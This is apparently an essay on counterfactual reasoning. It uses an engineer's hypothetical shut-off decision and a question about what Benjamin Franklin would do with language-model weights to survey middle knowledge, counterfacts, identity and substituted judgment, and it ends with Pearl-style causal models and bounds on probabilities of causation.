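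Suppose the logs show that Mara closed the river intake when 200 litres of diesel had leaked upstream. Then she would presumably have closed it for 300 litres too, unless the larger spill gave her a new reason to keep it open, such as needing the water to fight a fire. In the attack, she would have had a stronger reason to stop the supply than during the spill, because poison is worse than diesel, but also a stronger reason to keep it running, because a hospital would have been left without water. When the reasons on both sides get stronger, we can't use the principle to infer what she would have done. A situation that nobody has faced before is likely to be like this.

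The principle can also connect two choices when the person never made either of them. The paper's example is Eve, who must either eat an apple or dance a jig. God can forbid one of them, and Eve has some desire to obey and none to disobey. If she would eat the apple even when God had forbidden it, she would certainly eat it when God had forbidden the jig instead. So God can forbid the jig, and she will obey. If she would not eat a forbidden apple, God can forbid the apple, and she will obey by dancing. Either way God can create a free person who does no wrong, assuming there is one thing she would do in each case. (The paper uses this against Plantinga, who had argued that God might have been unable to create free people who never do wrong.)

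Mara's unmade choices can be connected in the same way. Perhaps nobody knows whether she would have shut off the water on an unconfirmed report of poison. But if she would have, she would also have done so on a confirmed report, other things being equal. A system that answers "yes" for the unconfirmed report and "no" for the confirmed one is wrong about at least one of them.

### Primitive facts about what would have happened

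Suárez's unexplained properties have a modern counterpart that doesn't involve God. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) accepts primitive facts about what would have happened, which he calls counterfacts, so that ordinary counterfactuals can be true even if the world is chancy.

His model uses pairs of possible worlds. In the pair $\langle w_i, w_j \rangle$, $w_i$ is the actual world and $w_j$ is the world that would have been actual if some supposition had been true. Take the supposition that the deputy rings Mara. Let $w_1$ be a world where he rings and she approves the shut-off, $w_2$ a world where he rings and she refuses, and $w_3$ a world where he doesn't ring. Now compare

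$$\langle w_3, w_1 \rangle \quad \text{and} \quad \langle w_3, w_2 \rangle.$$

Everything that actually happens is the same in both cases, down to the last atom in Mara's brain. But in one she would have approved if he had rung, and in the other she would have refused.

This conflicts with Humean supervenience, the thesis that all truths depend on the ordinary facts about what actually happens. Stefánsson accepts the conflict and notes that some philosophers think quantum mechanics is inconsistent with the thesis anyway.

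It may seem that nobody could have evidence about such facts. Stefánsson replies that evidence about chances will do. A person's credence in a counterfactual should equal their average estimate of the chance of C given A, weighted by how likely they think each estimate is to be right:

$$Cr(A \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} C) = \sum_i Cr(CH_i)\, Ch_i(C \mid A).$$

Here $CH_i$ is the hypothesis that $Ch_i$ gives the true chances. Suppose the deputy thinks Mara's chance of approving was equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.7. Then his credence that she would have approved should be $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.8$. He can improve his estimate by looking at what she did in similar circumstances.

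Stefánsson also proposes that "she might have refused" can mean that the ordinary facts don't rule out that she would have refused. It can still be true that she would have approved. He suggests that saying both sounds odd because mentioning what might have happened makes us demand more certainty before we claim to know what would have happened.

However, Stefánsson's view requires a great many of these facts. "If the deputy had rung" doesn't specify a call, so there must also be a fact about exactly which call the deputy would have made. Stefánsson discusses a similar case, in which a man might have whispered about a robbery to a discreet friend or shouted about it to a whole pub. Stefánsson concedes that some people will find it implausible that there is a fact about which the man would have done, but he accepts this consequence.

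Hájek raises a more extreme case against Stalnaker's single closest world, the supposition "if things had been different from how they actually are". Things could have been different in countless ways, yet there would have to be one world, specified in every detail, that would have been actual. Hájek asks what could make that so. The same question arises here if each supposition has its own counterfact, and Stefánsson has to answer that nothing makes it so, because the fact is primitive.

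That is hard to believe, and it helps the designers little. If Mara's chance of approving was one half, no evidence could show whether the counterfact is that she would have approved or that she would not have. If her chance was 0.97, the system should be 97% confident that she would have approved, but it could use the same figure if there were no counterfact.

### Character and dispositions

If asked what makes it true that she would have shut off the water, Mara's colleagues would probably describe what she is like. Adams admits that a similar example perplexes him. Suppose he had asked a butcher for a pound of ground beef. We would normally say that the butcher would *certainly* have sold it to him if the butcher had any. The butcher's character and habits point that way, and he had no motive to refuse. Yet we also think he would have sold it freely.

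Adams sees three ways to describe the case. The first is that the butcher would only probably have sold the meat, and we ignore the tiny chance that he would have refused. The second is that his character would have caused him to sell it, so he would not have been free in Molina's sense. The third is that his character makes the sale certain without causing it. Adams finds the third the least plausible, because he can't see what "making certain" could mean other than causing, but he isn't entirely happy with the first two either.

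"Mara would not have added poison" is like the claim about the butcher. Everything we know about her counts against her adding poison, and nothing counts in favour of it. The system should behave the same way whether we call the claim certain or just extremely probable. It is harder to say what she would have done with the valves, because her concern for the hospital conflicts with her fear of poisoning people.

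Someone might still say that Mara had a disposition to put safety first, and that this makes it true that she would have shut off the water. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, such as a fragile glass's tendency to break when dropped. Unlike counterfacts, dispositions seem to belong to the actual Mara, and her record is evidence of them.

But something can mask a disposition, stopping it from showing without removing it. A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, but it would not break if you dropped it. Similarly, Mara could have been a cautious engineer all her life and still have refused to approve the shut-off that night. The deputy might have begun by telling her that a surgeon had just started an operation, or Mara might have had a fever and wanted to get off the telephone. So "Mara is cautious" can be true when "she would have shut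 off the water" is false.

We could say instead that she would have shut off the water *unless something masked her caution*. If we don't specify what counts as a mask, this comes close to saying that she would have done it unless she wouldn't. We could list the possible masks, such as fever, panic and bad information, but we can't be sure the list is complete for a kind of attack nobody has seen. We also have to decide whether her concern for the hospital masks her caution or is equally part of her character.

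### If her choice is determined, and if it isn't

How much this matters depends on whether causes would have determined Mara's answer. In the table, we assume we have specified the call completely. In the right-hand column, Mara has some chance of giving either answer.

| View | Causes determine her answer | Causes leave her answer open |
|---|---|---|
| Middle knowledge (Molina, Suárez, Plantinga) | One answer is true, but she would not give it freely | One answer is true, and God knows which |
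| Grounding objection | One answer is true because of the causes | Neither is true, though "she would probably approve" may be |
| Primitive counterfacts | One answer is true | One answer is true, and nothing else makes it so |
| Conditional chance of 1 | One answer is true | Both are false |
| Character and dispositions | One answer is true, because her dispositions and the circumstances cause it | Her dispositions make one answer more likely but don't settle it |

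If causes determine Mara's answer, all five views agree that there can be a fact about what she would answer for the system to predict, although it may be very hard to find. If they don't, only middle knowledge and primitive counterfacts guarantee such a fact, and both require accepting facts about Mara that nothing else about her explains.

Nobody knows which column describes Mara. Many philosophers think that people can be free even if causes determine their choices, so her feeling free when she decides doesn't show which column is right. The designers can say "she would probably have shut off the water" in either case, if her record supports it.

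## Historical figures, modern technology and what is held fixed

Mara's record is useful partly because her logs cover the same plant that the attackers chose. When we ask what a historical figure would do with a modern invention, nearly everything around the person has to change, and we have to decide how much of the person changes too. The standard example is a pair of sentences about Julius Caesar commanding an army in a modern war, which Quine took, with small changes, from Nelson Goodman. According to one, Caesar would use the atom bomb, and according to the other, he would use catapults.

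"Caesar would use the atom bomb in a modern war" and "Caesar would use catapults in a modern war" can both sound right, depending on what we hold fixed. If we keep Caesar's ruthlessness and give him a modern general's knowledge of weapons, he uses the bomb. If we also keep his own knowledge of weapons, which ended with his death in 44 BC, he uses catapults.

### The speaker's purpose

*Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?* (Rieger, 2017) quotes at length Quine's explanation that a counterfactual is a "dramatic projection". We pretend to believe the antecedent and see how convincing we then find the consequent. To know which features of the real world to keep, we have to guess what the speaker is trying to show. Quine thought people are more likely to hear the sentence about the bomb because it better fits a lesson somebody would want to teach, presumably about ruthless commanders.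 A speaker who wanted to show that generals always fight the previous war could use the sentence about the catapults.

Quine concluded that counterfactuals have no place in the strict language of science. Lewis accepted most of Quine's explanation but not his conclusion. He thought we could rightly say either sentence about Caesar in Korea, though not both together, because each is true in some contexts. How similar two worlds are depends on how much weight we give to different respects of comparison. Rieger reports that Lewis compared this to asking whether Seattle is more like San Francisco or Los Angeles, where the answer depends on how much one cares about climate, architecture and so on. Lewis thought our purposes usually fix these weights well enough for many counterfactuals to be definitely true, but he conceded that some are too vague for serious use.

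Rieger is less optimistic. A listener can understand "I am hungry" by knowing only who is speaking and when, but to understand a counterfactual they need to know what the speaker intends to hold fixed, and the speaker may have nothing particular in mind. For example, someone who types "What would Caesar do?" into a computer has probably not decided whether Caesar knows about radar.

Lewis observes that listeners tend to fill this gap with an interpretation that gives what the speaker says a chance of being true. This is polite in conversation, but a system with the same habit would agree with one user that Caesar would drop the bomb and with another that he would build catapults.

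### Asking Benjamin Franklin about a language model

Suppose a company has trained a language model, a program that writes text, and wants to know whether Benjamin Franklin would publish its weights. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who has a copy can run the model and alter it, and the company can't call the copies back. The question could mean at least four things:

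| Reading | What we keep | What we change |
|---|---|---|
| Franklin arrives today, unbriefed | His body, memories, beliefs and character in some chosen year | His surroundings |
| Franklin arrives and studies for ten years | His body, his memories, and whatever part of his character survives the teaching | His surroundings and most of his beliefs about the world |
| Franklin is born in 1980 to descendants of his family | Some ancestry and perhaps the name | His parents, upbringing, education and memories |
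| Somebody alive today has Franklin's recorded character | The traits that biographers find in the record | Everything else, including the person |

Franklin's record gives some support to both answers. He wrote in his autobiography that he turned down a patent on his stove because people who benefit from others' inventions should share their own freely. As a printer, he defended publishing opinions he disagreed with, though he said he refused to print things that could do anyone real injury. He also printed paper money for several colonies, using casts of real leaves whose fine veins forgers could not engrave by hand, and he kept the method secret. The company would like him to judge whether the weights are more like the stove design, which he shared, or the casting method, which he did not.

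An unbriefed Franklin can't do that. Nobody doubts that he is Franklin, and the whole record is evidence about him, but it shows how he decided questions he understood. Like the Caesar who uses catapults, he has only the knowledge of his own time. A colonial printer asked to publish some weights may well think of a table of weights and measures, and he would gladly print one. "Franklin would say yes" could then be true but useless to the company.

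Ten years of study would correct Franklin's misunderstanding. By ordinary standards he would still be Franklin, since learning doesn't turn someone into a different person. He seems to have taken this for granted. In a letter of 1773 he wished that someone could preserve him in a cask of Madeira wine and revive him a century later, so that he could see how America had turned out. But his old opinions are now weaker evidence, because we also need to know how he would respond to a great deal of new information. The best evidence of that is how he had changed his mind before. He held people in slavery for decades, but became president of an abolition society in 1787. That same year he told the Constitutional Convention that better information had often made him change his opinion on important subjects. This supports the prediction that he would learn from his teachers, but it doesn't show what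 he would conclude about the weights.

It is unclear whether a Franklin born in 1980 would be the same person. In lectures he gave in 1970, Saul Kripke asked whether Queen Elizabeth II could have been the daughter of Mr and Mrs Truman. The Trumans could have had a daughter who looked just like her and even became queen, but Kripke thought this would have been a different woman. On his view, a person's life could have gone differently once it had begun, but the person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. Philosophers call this the necessity of origin. If Kripke is right, Franklin, who was born in 1706 to Josiah Franklin and Abiah Folger, could not have been the child of any couple living in 1980. The antecedent is then impossible, and on the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis every counterfactual that begins with it is trivially true, including both the claim that Franklin would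 have published the weights and the claim that he would have burned them.

We can change the story to satisfy Kripke. Suppose someone had stored the fertilised egg in 1705 and a surrogate mother had given birth to the child in 1980. The child has the right origin, so Kripke's argument gives no reason to deny that he is Franklin. But this Franklin never worked in his brother's printing shop or negotiated with the French. The historical Franklin's recorded opinions would help us predict his views about as much as the opinions of an identical twin who grew up on another continent.

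Rieger's paper opens with an old joke. A father tells his son to talk about food, family and philosophy on a first date. The boy asks the girl whether she likes potato pancakes and then whether she has a sister, and she says no to both. So he turns to philosophy and asks, "If you had a sister, would she like potato pancakes?" Rieger thinks the joke is funny because people find it absurd that there should be a fact about this. The same doubt applies, almost as strongly, to what Franklin would do if he had had none of his experiences.

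The historical record is good evidence about a modern person with Franklin's character, because we used the record to define that person. On Kripke's view, however, that person isn't Franklin.

### "If I were you"

People often suppose that one person is another, usually to give advice. Kocurek's *Counteridenticals* discusses sentences such as "If I were you, I would bet on that horse." Kripke also argued that facts about identity are necessary, which makes these sentences puzzling. If you and I are two people, we could not have been one, so the antecedent is impossible. On the standard theories, the advice is then trivially true, even if the horse is a bad bet.

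"If I were you, I would bet on that horse" seems to have content of its own, beyond anything it is used to suggest. Kocurek tests this by adding "I doubt that". "If you lose, you lose" is trivially true, but it can convey that someone should stop worrying. "I doubt that if you lose, you lose" sounds odd, because the implied message disappears and only the trivial sentence is left. "I doubt that if I were you, I would bet on that horse" sounds fine, so the original seems to have content that can be doubted.

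Kocurek thinks that reading "if I were you" as "if I were in your position" is too simple as it stands. These sentences can behave oddly. If Alice is running for mayor and tells Beth, "If I were you, I would vote for me," she is asking for Beth's vote. If she says "I would vote for myself" instead, she seems to be advising Beth to vote for Beth. The order of the pronouns matters too, although identity is symmetric. "If I were you, I would bet on that horse" is advice, but "If you were me, I would bet on that horse" is not.

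Kocurek's solution is a version of Lewis's counterpart theory, on which what is possible for you depends on your counterparts, the people in other worlds who resemble you in the relevant respects. Schwarz, in *Counterpart theory and the paradox of occasional identity*, uses several counterpart relations, which depend on the sort of thing in question. This suits the Franklin case, where the child from the stored egg is Franklin's counterpart by origin and the modern person with his traits is his counterpart by character. If we go by character, we can correctly say that *Franklin* would publish the weights because that modern person would.

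Someone who prefers Kripke's view can avoid the dispute by leaving out Franklin's name and asking what a person with these traits would do. The company loses nothing, since it wanted his judgement rather than his ancestry. A strict test of identity picks out the wrong man for this purpose, because the child from the stored egg passes it but has almost none of the traits that made Franklin worth asking.

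Even with Franklin's character settled, "if Franklin ran this company" can mean two things. *Counterfactuals*, a master's thesis on such sentences, separates an advice reading from an "imagine" reading. Someone giving advice applies their own judgement to the other person's choice. On the "imagine" reading, the speaker imagines having the other person's life, as when someone stuck at a desk envies a friend and says, "If I were you, I would already be done with all of my papers." If the sentence about Franklin is read as advice, he applies his judgement to the company's decision. On the "imagine" reading, he also has the chief executive's debts, investors and promises, and if he takes on enough of these, he may do whatever the chief executive was going to do anyway.

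### The smallest rewrite of history

Historians have tried to constrain such questions with the rule that a counterfactual should alter as little of the established past as possible. Later writers credit this rule to the sociologist Max Weber, who in 1906 used counterfactuals to judge which events had mattered in history. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin included it among six tests for counterfactuals about world politics in a book they edited in 1996.

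The rule can settle some cases that look like ties, perhaps including Bizet and Verdi. Rieger points out that Verdi was born near Parma in 1813, when the area was part of Napoleon's empire, so making both men French may require a smaller change than making both Italian.

The same rule gives a silly result for Franklin. To keep as much history as possible, we should take him from just before his death on 17 April 1790, when he was 84 and barely able to speak. If we took him in good health from 1776, somebody else would have to negotiate the alliance with France, and we would have to change the history of the American Revolution. Lewis's ranking of worlds has the same fault in Hájek's example of the finger-clicks on New Year's Eve.

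The rule works best when the antecedent could have come about by ordinary means, as when a general loses a battle he in fact narrowly won, because some ways of bringing it about are then more plausible than others. Nothing could plausibly have brought Franklin to a modern computer company, so plausibility doesn't help us choose between versions of the story. Such a story can still make a point about openness or secrecy, but then the speaker's purpose determines which version we choose.

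Another of Tetlock and Belkin's tests, which is more useful here, requires the antecedent to be compatible with the other assumptions we use to infer the consequent. For example, the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated how the United States would have developed without railways, and suggested that people might have invented motor vehicles sooner. Jon Elster objected that any theory of invention that predicted early cars would probably predict railways as well. A similar objection applies to the Franklin who studies for ten years. As a young printer, Franklin wrote that truth usually beats error when both get a fair hearing. If the company relies on that belief to predict that he would publish, it has to explain why he would still hold it after ten years of reading about automated propaganda.

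### James Madison and the video games

American judges face a version of the same question because of originalism, the view that the Constitution's words should keep the meaning they had when the country adopted them. In November 2010 the Supreme Court heard a case about California's ban on selling violent video games to children. Justice Antonin Scalia, an originalist, pressed the state's lawyer on whether the First Amendment had ever allowed such a ban. Justice Samuel Alito said that Scalia wanted to know "what James Madison thought about video games", and asked whether Madison had enjoyed them. Scalia replied that he wanted to know what Madison thought about violence.

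Scalia's reply avoids the counterfactual. People in 1791 had views about violent stories and left evidence of them, so nobody has to imagine what Madison would think of video games. Many originalists also say they are interested in what the public understood the words to mean, not in what any one founder would have said about a new case. Avoiding the counterfactual seems a good strategy for Franklin too. We could ask what he did with useful inventions instead of what he would do with the weights.

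But we have to choose how to describe the new case. When the Court struck the law down in 2011, Scalia wrote for the majority that the country had no tradition of restricting children's access to depictions of violence. Justice Clarence Thomas, also an originalist, dissented. He argued that the founding generation gave parents authority over what their children read and heard, and that free speech therefore did not include a right to address children without going through their parents. Both men looked to the past but reached different answers, largely because Scalia treated the case as one about violence and Thomas treated it as one about children. Similarly, Franklin's stove is the precedent if we describe the weights as a useful invention, but his leaf casts are the precedent if we describe the weights as something criminals could exploit.

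### What the patient would have decided

The same problem arises in medicine under the rule of substituted judgment, which requires a surrogate to decide as the patient would have if competent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, the orthodox legal view is that surrogates should follow any written instructions the patient left. Without instructions, they should work out the decision from the patient's past choices and values. If that fails, they should ask what would be best for the patient.

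Broström traces the rule to nineteenth-century law on "lunatics". When a relative asked for a share of a lunatic's surplus income, the court considered whether the lunatic would have given the money if sane. Some courts asked what this particular person would have done, and required evidence about him. Others asked what "any reasonable lunatic" would have done, so the relative needed to show little more than that the request was reasonable. How a court read "if he were sane" could therefore decide who got the money.

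Edward Wierenga raised a further difficulty with the word "competent" in the case of Brother Fox, the priest in a coma. Fox had said that doctors could withdraw a respirator from a patient who was deeply unconscious and beyond hope. If he had been competent, he would have been conscious and not beyond hope, so presumably he would have wanted to keep the respirator. The judge in the earlier case of Karen Quinlan, a young woman in a vegetative state, had tried to avoid this problem by supposing that she became "miraculously lucid for an interval" and knew that she would soon relapse. Wierenga replied that a patient who had just had one miracle might ask to stay alive in the hope of another.

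Nagasawa's neater solution is to imagine Fox competent in another possible world and ask what he decides there about the respirator in *this* one, where he is unconscious. This separates Fox's condition while judging from the condition he is judging. We could likewise leave Franklin in Philadelphia and ask him to judge our situation from there. But somebody has to describe our situation to him, and Nagasawa's solution doesn't settle how much they tell him.

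This is part of the gap that *What the patient would have decided* finds in the rule, and Broström lists several ways to fill it. The surrogate could imagine the patient as he was when last competent, or "at the height of his or her powers". The surrogate could also go by what would be characteristic of the patient, or imagine somewhat ideal conditions, with the patient having all the relevant facts and having thought them over. For Franklin, these would give us, respectively, the dying man of 1790, perhaps the diplomat of 1778, the Franklin of the biographies, and the Franklin who has studied for ten years.

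Broström thinks what we hold fixed should depend on why we care about the patient's hypothetical decision. The usual reason is autonomy, so we should presumably keep the patient's own values. But a patient's values can change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has always identified with her intellect and does not want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer minds the loss and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin would give authority to the values she held while she could still run her own life. Agnieszka Jaworska would give it to her present values, as long as she still genuinely values things. Both views require someone to choose which point in her life to take her values from.

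Broström suggests that imagining what the patient would decide serves a different purpose, which is to show respect. This rules out some versions, since it would be disrespectful to imagine the patient at their most confused, but it doesn't require a single exact version. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* faults the possible-worlds repairs for neglecting the rule's moral point. If respect is the point, a surrogate who sincerely tries and gets the answer wrong has not failed the patient in the way that matters most. This view is humane toward families in hospitals, but it helps less at the waterworks, because a wrong decision affects the town's water even if the system was respectful to Mara.

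Nagasawa argues against using an average person's choice to decide for a patient like John Storar, who was never competent, because nothing suggests that Storar would have been average if he had been competent. A New York court compared asking what Storar would want if he were competent to asking "if it snowed all summer would it then be winter?" The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a middle case, in which a child or a mildly impaired patient may be unable to compare two treatments but may care deeply about painting or dancing. A surrogate can work out which treatment better serves that interest, although this is a judgement about the patient's interests rather than a reconstruction of what the patient would freely choose.

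Wrigley argues more generally that we often can't determine whether claims about what a patient would have decided are true, and that there is also a strong requirement to interpret many counterfactuals charitably, as true. Suppose a son imagines his mother as she was at sixty and says she would have refused an operation, while her daughter imagines her as she was last year and says she would have accepted it. A charitable listener would have to agree with both, which wouldn't help the surgeon decide whether to operate.

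### Whether a fuller description settles the matter

One objection is that all this is ordinary ambiguity, and that once we specify which version of Franklin we mean, the question has an answer, or at least poses no special problem.

Stalnaker made a similar point in reply to J. L. Mackie, who discussed a sentence about a wet match, to the effect that it would have stayed unlit even if you had struck it. The sentence is true if you would have struck the match while it was wet, but false if you are a careful person who would have dried it first. Mackie took this to show that possible-worlds theories don't really give truth conditions. Stalnaker answered that the sentence can express different claims in different contexts, and that each claim can still be definitely true or false.

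This answers Mackie and means that dependence on context is not the same as indeterminacy. We could take Franklin from Paris on a particular morning in 1778, give him a list of teachers and books, and fix the wording of the question. If his choice isn't a matter of chance, there may be a fact about what this Franklin would do.

But the answer can depend on who writes the list. Franklin might publish the weights after ten years with programmers who publish all their work, but lock them away after ten years with detectives who investigate computer crime. A company that already wants to publish can choose his teachers accordingly and then truthfully announce that Franklin would agree. The fuller description gives the question a definite answer, but only by adding the company's own preferences.

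The list would also have to be very long. Rieger contrasts counterfactuals with other context-dependent sentences, such as "everyone is here", which we can usually rewrite to say exactly who "everyone" is. With a counterfactual, what we hold fixed and what we let vary can be arbitrarily complicated, so in general we can't write it all out.

An example from Sidney Morgenbesser shows that describing the situation may not be enough either. A friend offers you good odds on a coin landing heads. You refuse the bet, the coin is tossed, and it lands heads, although nothing determined that it would. Many people say you would have won if you had bet on heads, because your bet would not have affected the coin. Ian Phillips disagrees, because an undetermined toss could have gone differently. Both sides know all the facts of the case and still disagree about whether to hold the result of the toss fixed.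 Rieger thinks nothing settles the dispute.

The same question comes up during Franklin's ten years of study. Suppose that, in the actual world, a criminal happened to use another company's published weights in a serious attack during that time. If we hold the attack fixed, Franklin reads about it and may become more cautious, but if we let chance events run afresh, it may never happen. A complete description would also need a rule about this, and most people who ask what Franklin would do have never thought about it.

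### Answers that hold on every reasonable reading

Sometimes the choice of reading makes no difference. Let $R$ be the set of reasonable readings, and let $A_r$ be the antecedent as reading $r$ spells it out. We can call an answer $C$ stable when

$$A_r > C \text{ is true for every } r \text{ in } R.$$

This applies supervaluation to the choice of reading. Lewis relied on something similar when he said that many counterfactuals are true on every permissible way of weighing similarities. Bas van Fraassen thought that context made counterfactuals unsuitable for science, but he made an exception for those with the same truth value in every context.

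Neither of the sentences about Caesar is stable. "If Caesar were in command, he would use the most powerful weapon he understood" probably is, because it covers both the bomb and the catapults, and we still learn something about Caesar from it. Weber discussed the two shots outside the palace in Berlin that set off the street fighting there in March 1848. He thought the shots were not decisive because, given conditions in the city, some other incident would have started a revolution. If he was right, we can remove the shots by supposing that the guns misfired, that the soldiers stayed in barracks, or that it rained, and the conclusion is the same.

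A plausible candidate for a stable claim about Franklin is that he would want to see the model work before deciding anything. He was curious about machines and spent years experimenting with electricity, so this seems likely to be true whether he is unbriefed, has had ten years of study, or is a modern person with the same character. It may be false of the child from the stored egg, who could have grown up without that curiosity. If that reading belongs in $R$, hardly anything about Franklin is stable.

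So we have to decide which readings are reasonable, and the purpose of the question is the natural guide. A company that wants to use Franklin's judgement can leave out a Franklin who never acquired it. A geneticist studying how much of character is inherited might be interested only in that Franklin. We should give the reason for leaving out a reading before anyone knows the answer on that reading. Otherwise we could make any answer stable by dropping the readings that lead to a different one.

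Vague answers are more stable than precise ones, so "Franklin would have an opinion" would easily pass a test of stability despite being uninformative. Agreement between readings also isn't independent confirmation, because the unbriefed Franklin, the student and the modern person are all based on the same letters and biographies. If the biographers have exaggerated Franklin's curiosity, the mistake will affect all three.

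The waterworks designers can interpret the question in far fewer ways, since they don't have to imagine Mara two centuries after her own time. If she would warn the hospital with or without a laboratory report, the system can warn it without the designers deciding whether she has the report. But if she would close the valves only with the report, they have to specify what she knows when she decides.

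## Choice probabilities and individual counterfactuals

Suppose the designers settle every detail of the question and learn Mara's exact policy, meaning her probability of taking each action in each situation. They could then forecast her decisions as well as chance allows. But they still might not know what she would have done on a particular past occasion if one thing about it had been different.

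Contractors often ask Mara for permission to close a water main for a morning's repairs. She approves with probability 0.7 if they phone and 0.6 if they write. We assume that each contractor tosses a coin to decide whether to phone or write, so the choice is unrelated to Mara's mood or the merits of the repair. On Tuesday a contractor phones and she approves. Would she have approved if he had written?

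### Pearl's three steps

The usual way to calculate an answer comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and uses a structural causal model. This is a set of equations that fix each variable from its causes and from background factors that the model doesn't explain. Mara's model needs only one background factor, $U$, a number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. We can think of $U$ as how strict she feels when a request arrives, and suppose that it varies independently from one request to the next. Her answer might follow this equation:

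- By phone, she approves if $U \le 0.7$.
- By letter, she approves if $U \le 0.6$.

This reproduces her policy, because $U$ is at most 0.7 for 70% of requests and at most 0.6 for 60% of them. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, describe Pearl's procedure, which has three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Infer the background factors from what happened. Mara approved by phone, so $U$ was at most 0.7, and every value up to 0.7 is still equally likely.
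2. *Action.* Change the antecedent. We set the medium to "letter" and leave $U$ and the equation for her answer as they were.
3. *Prediction.* Recompute. She approves by letter if $U$ is at most 0.6, which has probability $0.6/0.7 \approx 0.86$.

The second step prevents backtracking, which here would mean asking why the contractor would have written and then revising Mara's day to fit. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (Barbero and Sandu, 2018) compares this kind of intervention to the small miracle in Lewis's theory.

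If we knew $U$, we wouldn't need a probability. She would have approved the letter if $U = 0.2$ and refused it if $U = 0.65$. The equations and the background factor fix one outcome, so conditional excluded middle (CEM) holds. Barbero and Sandu explain that CEM holds in the standard systems for the same reason. Those systems evaluate a counterfactual with every variable set to a definite value, and an intervention then produces just one new set of values. On this model, there is a definite answer about what she would have done, and 0.86 is our credence in it.

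Conditional excluded middle (CEM) can fail if the equations allow more than one outcome. Barbero's *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* gives the example of Alice, who has left her coin in her pocket. If we intervene so that she tosses it, the causal law allows both heads and tails. "It would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in every resulting scenario, so it is false, and so is "it would have landed tails". Lewis's account gives the same result for ties, but this approach doesn't need to compare worlds. Likewise, if nothing fixes how Mara would have answered a letter, both claims about her are false.

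Indeterministic models also differ in how they treat counterfactuals with true antecedents. In another of Barbero's examples, Bob has tossed a coin and got heads. An intervention that makes him toss that coin counts as a new toss, so it can come up tails. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) instead keeps the outcome that the actual causes produced. On that rule, as on the theories of Stalnaker and Lewis, it is true that Mara would approve if the contractor phoned on Tuesday, because he phoned and she approved. Neither approach determines what she would have done if he had sent a letter.

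### One policy, two mechanisms

The figure of 0.86 depends on the equation we chose, and other equations fit the same policy. To see how much the answer can vary, let $a$ be the probability that a request is one that Mara would approve by either route. Her policy fixes the totals in this table, and the other entries follow by subtraction.

| | Would approve by letter | Would refuse by letter | Total |
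|---|---|---|---|
| Would approve by phone | $a$ | $0.7 - a$ | 0.7 |
| Would refuse by phone | $0.6 - a$ | $a - 0.3$ | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

No probability can be negative, so $a$ lies between 0.3 and 0.6. We know that Mara approved by phone, which puts Tuesday's request in the top row, so we divide by 0.7:

$$0.43 \approx \frac{0.3}{0.7} \;\le\; P(\text{would have approved by letter}) \;\le\; \frac{0.6}{0.7} \approx 0.86.$$

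The strictness equation gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, suppose that $U$ instead measures how much Mara prefers paperwork to conversation at that moment. She still approves by phone if $U \le 0.7$, but she approves by letter if $U > 0.4$, so her approval probabilities are still 0.7 and 0.6. When $U = 0.2$, for example, she approves by phone but would have refused by letter. She approves both ways only when $U$ is between 0.4 and 0.7. Given that she approved by phone on Tuesday, the probability that she would have approved by letter is therefore $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43.

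One equation implies that she would very probably have approved the letter, and the other that she would probably have refused it. We couldn't tell which is right even from a complete record of her career, because each request arrives only one way. We could learn the two frequencies from the record, but we would never see both of her answers to the same request. So even perfect knowledge of her policy doesn't determine the individual counterfactual.

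Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive general bounds of this kind and show that they are as tight as the data allow. The bounds depend a good deal on the numbers. For a toy language model with two inputs and two outputs, Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, builds one mechanism that gives a counterfactual probability of 1 and another that gives 0, and concludes that such probabilities are "entirely unbounded". That would be right for Mara if she approved 30% of calls and 40% of letters, but not for 70% and 60%, which add up to more than 100%, so she must approve some requests whether they came by call or by letter.

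Knowing more about the day can narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half of Mara's days are quiet and half are busy. On quiet days she approves every call and 90% of letters, and on busy days she approves 40% of calls and 30% of letters. Her average approval rates are still 0.7 for calls and 0.6 for letters. However, $a$ must be exactly 0.9 on quiet days and between 0 and 0.3 on busy ones, so overall it lies between 0.45 and 0.6, and the answer lies between 0.64 and 0.86. If we know from the logs that Tuesday was quiet, the answer is exactly 0.9.

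### If nothing else settles her answer

Perhaps no background factor determines the outcome. Pearl assumes that a full enough list of causes would always determine it, and that probabilities reflect our ignorance of those causes. The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that in many cases no such factors exist, and concludes that the counterfactuals are then meaningless. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees that such factors are often missing but denies that this makes the counterfactuals meaningless.

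Beckers considers models that are causally complete, meaning that they leave out no cause that bears on the outcome, but still give only probabilities. In such a model, Mara's approval of the call can tell us nothing about how she would have treated a letter. If it did, some shared cause would be missing from the model. The two answers are therefore independent, and $a$ is $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. The answer about Tuesday is

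$$\frac{0.42}{0.7} = 0.6,$$

which is simply her probability of approving any letter. Hájek's account by conditional chance uses the same number, though it counts plain "she would have approved" as false.

This seems right if her decision is a fresh draw each time. But it also requires the model to be complete, and a model that includes only the medium surely isn't. If we add the quiet and busy days from above, and assume independence within each kind of day, $a$ becomes $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.12 = 0.51$. The answer rises from 0.6 to 0.73, because her approval is now evidence that the day was quiet. Adding her health or the weather might change the answer again. Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish and thinks it is most plausible for systems that people have built, such as computer programs.

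Determinism in physics wouldn't necessarily justify Pearl's assumption either. Beckers argues that even if the smallest details of the world obey deterministic laws, a model that uses coarser terms may have no realistic deterministic extension. Nobody has decided exactly which arrangements of atoms count as "being grateful" or "a civil war". The same is presumably true of "a routine request".

### The Gumbel-max model

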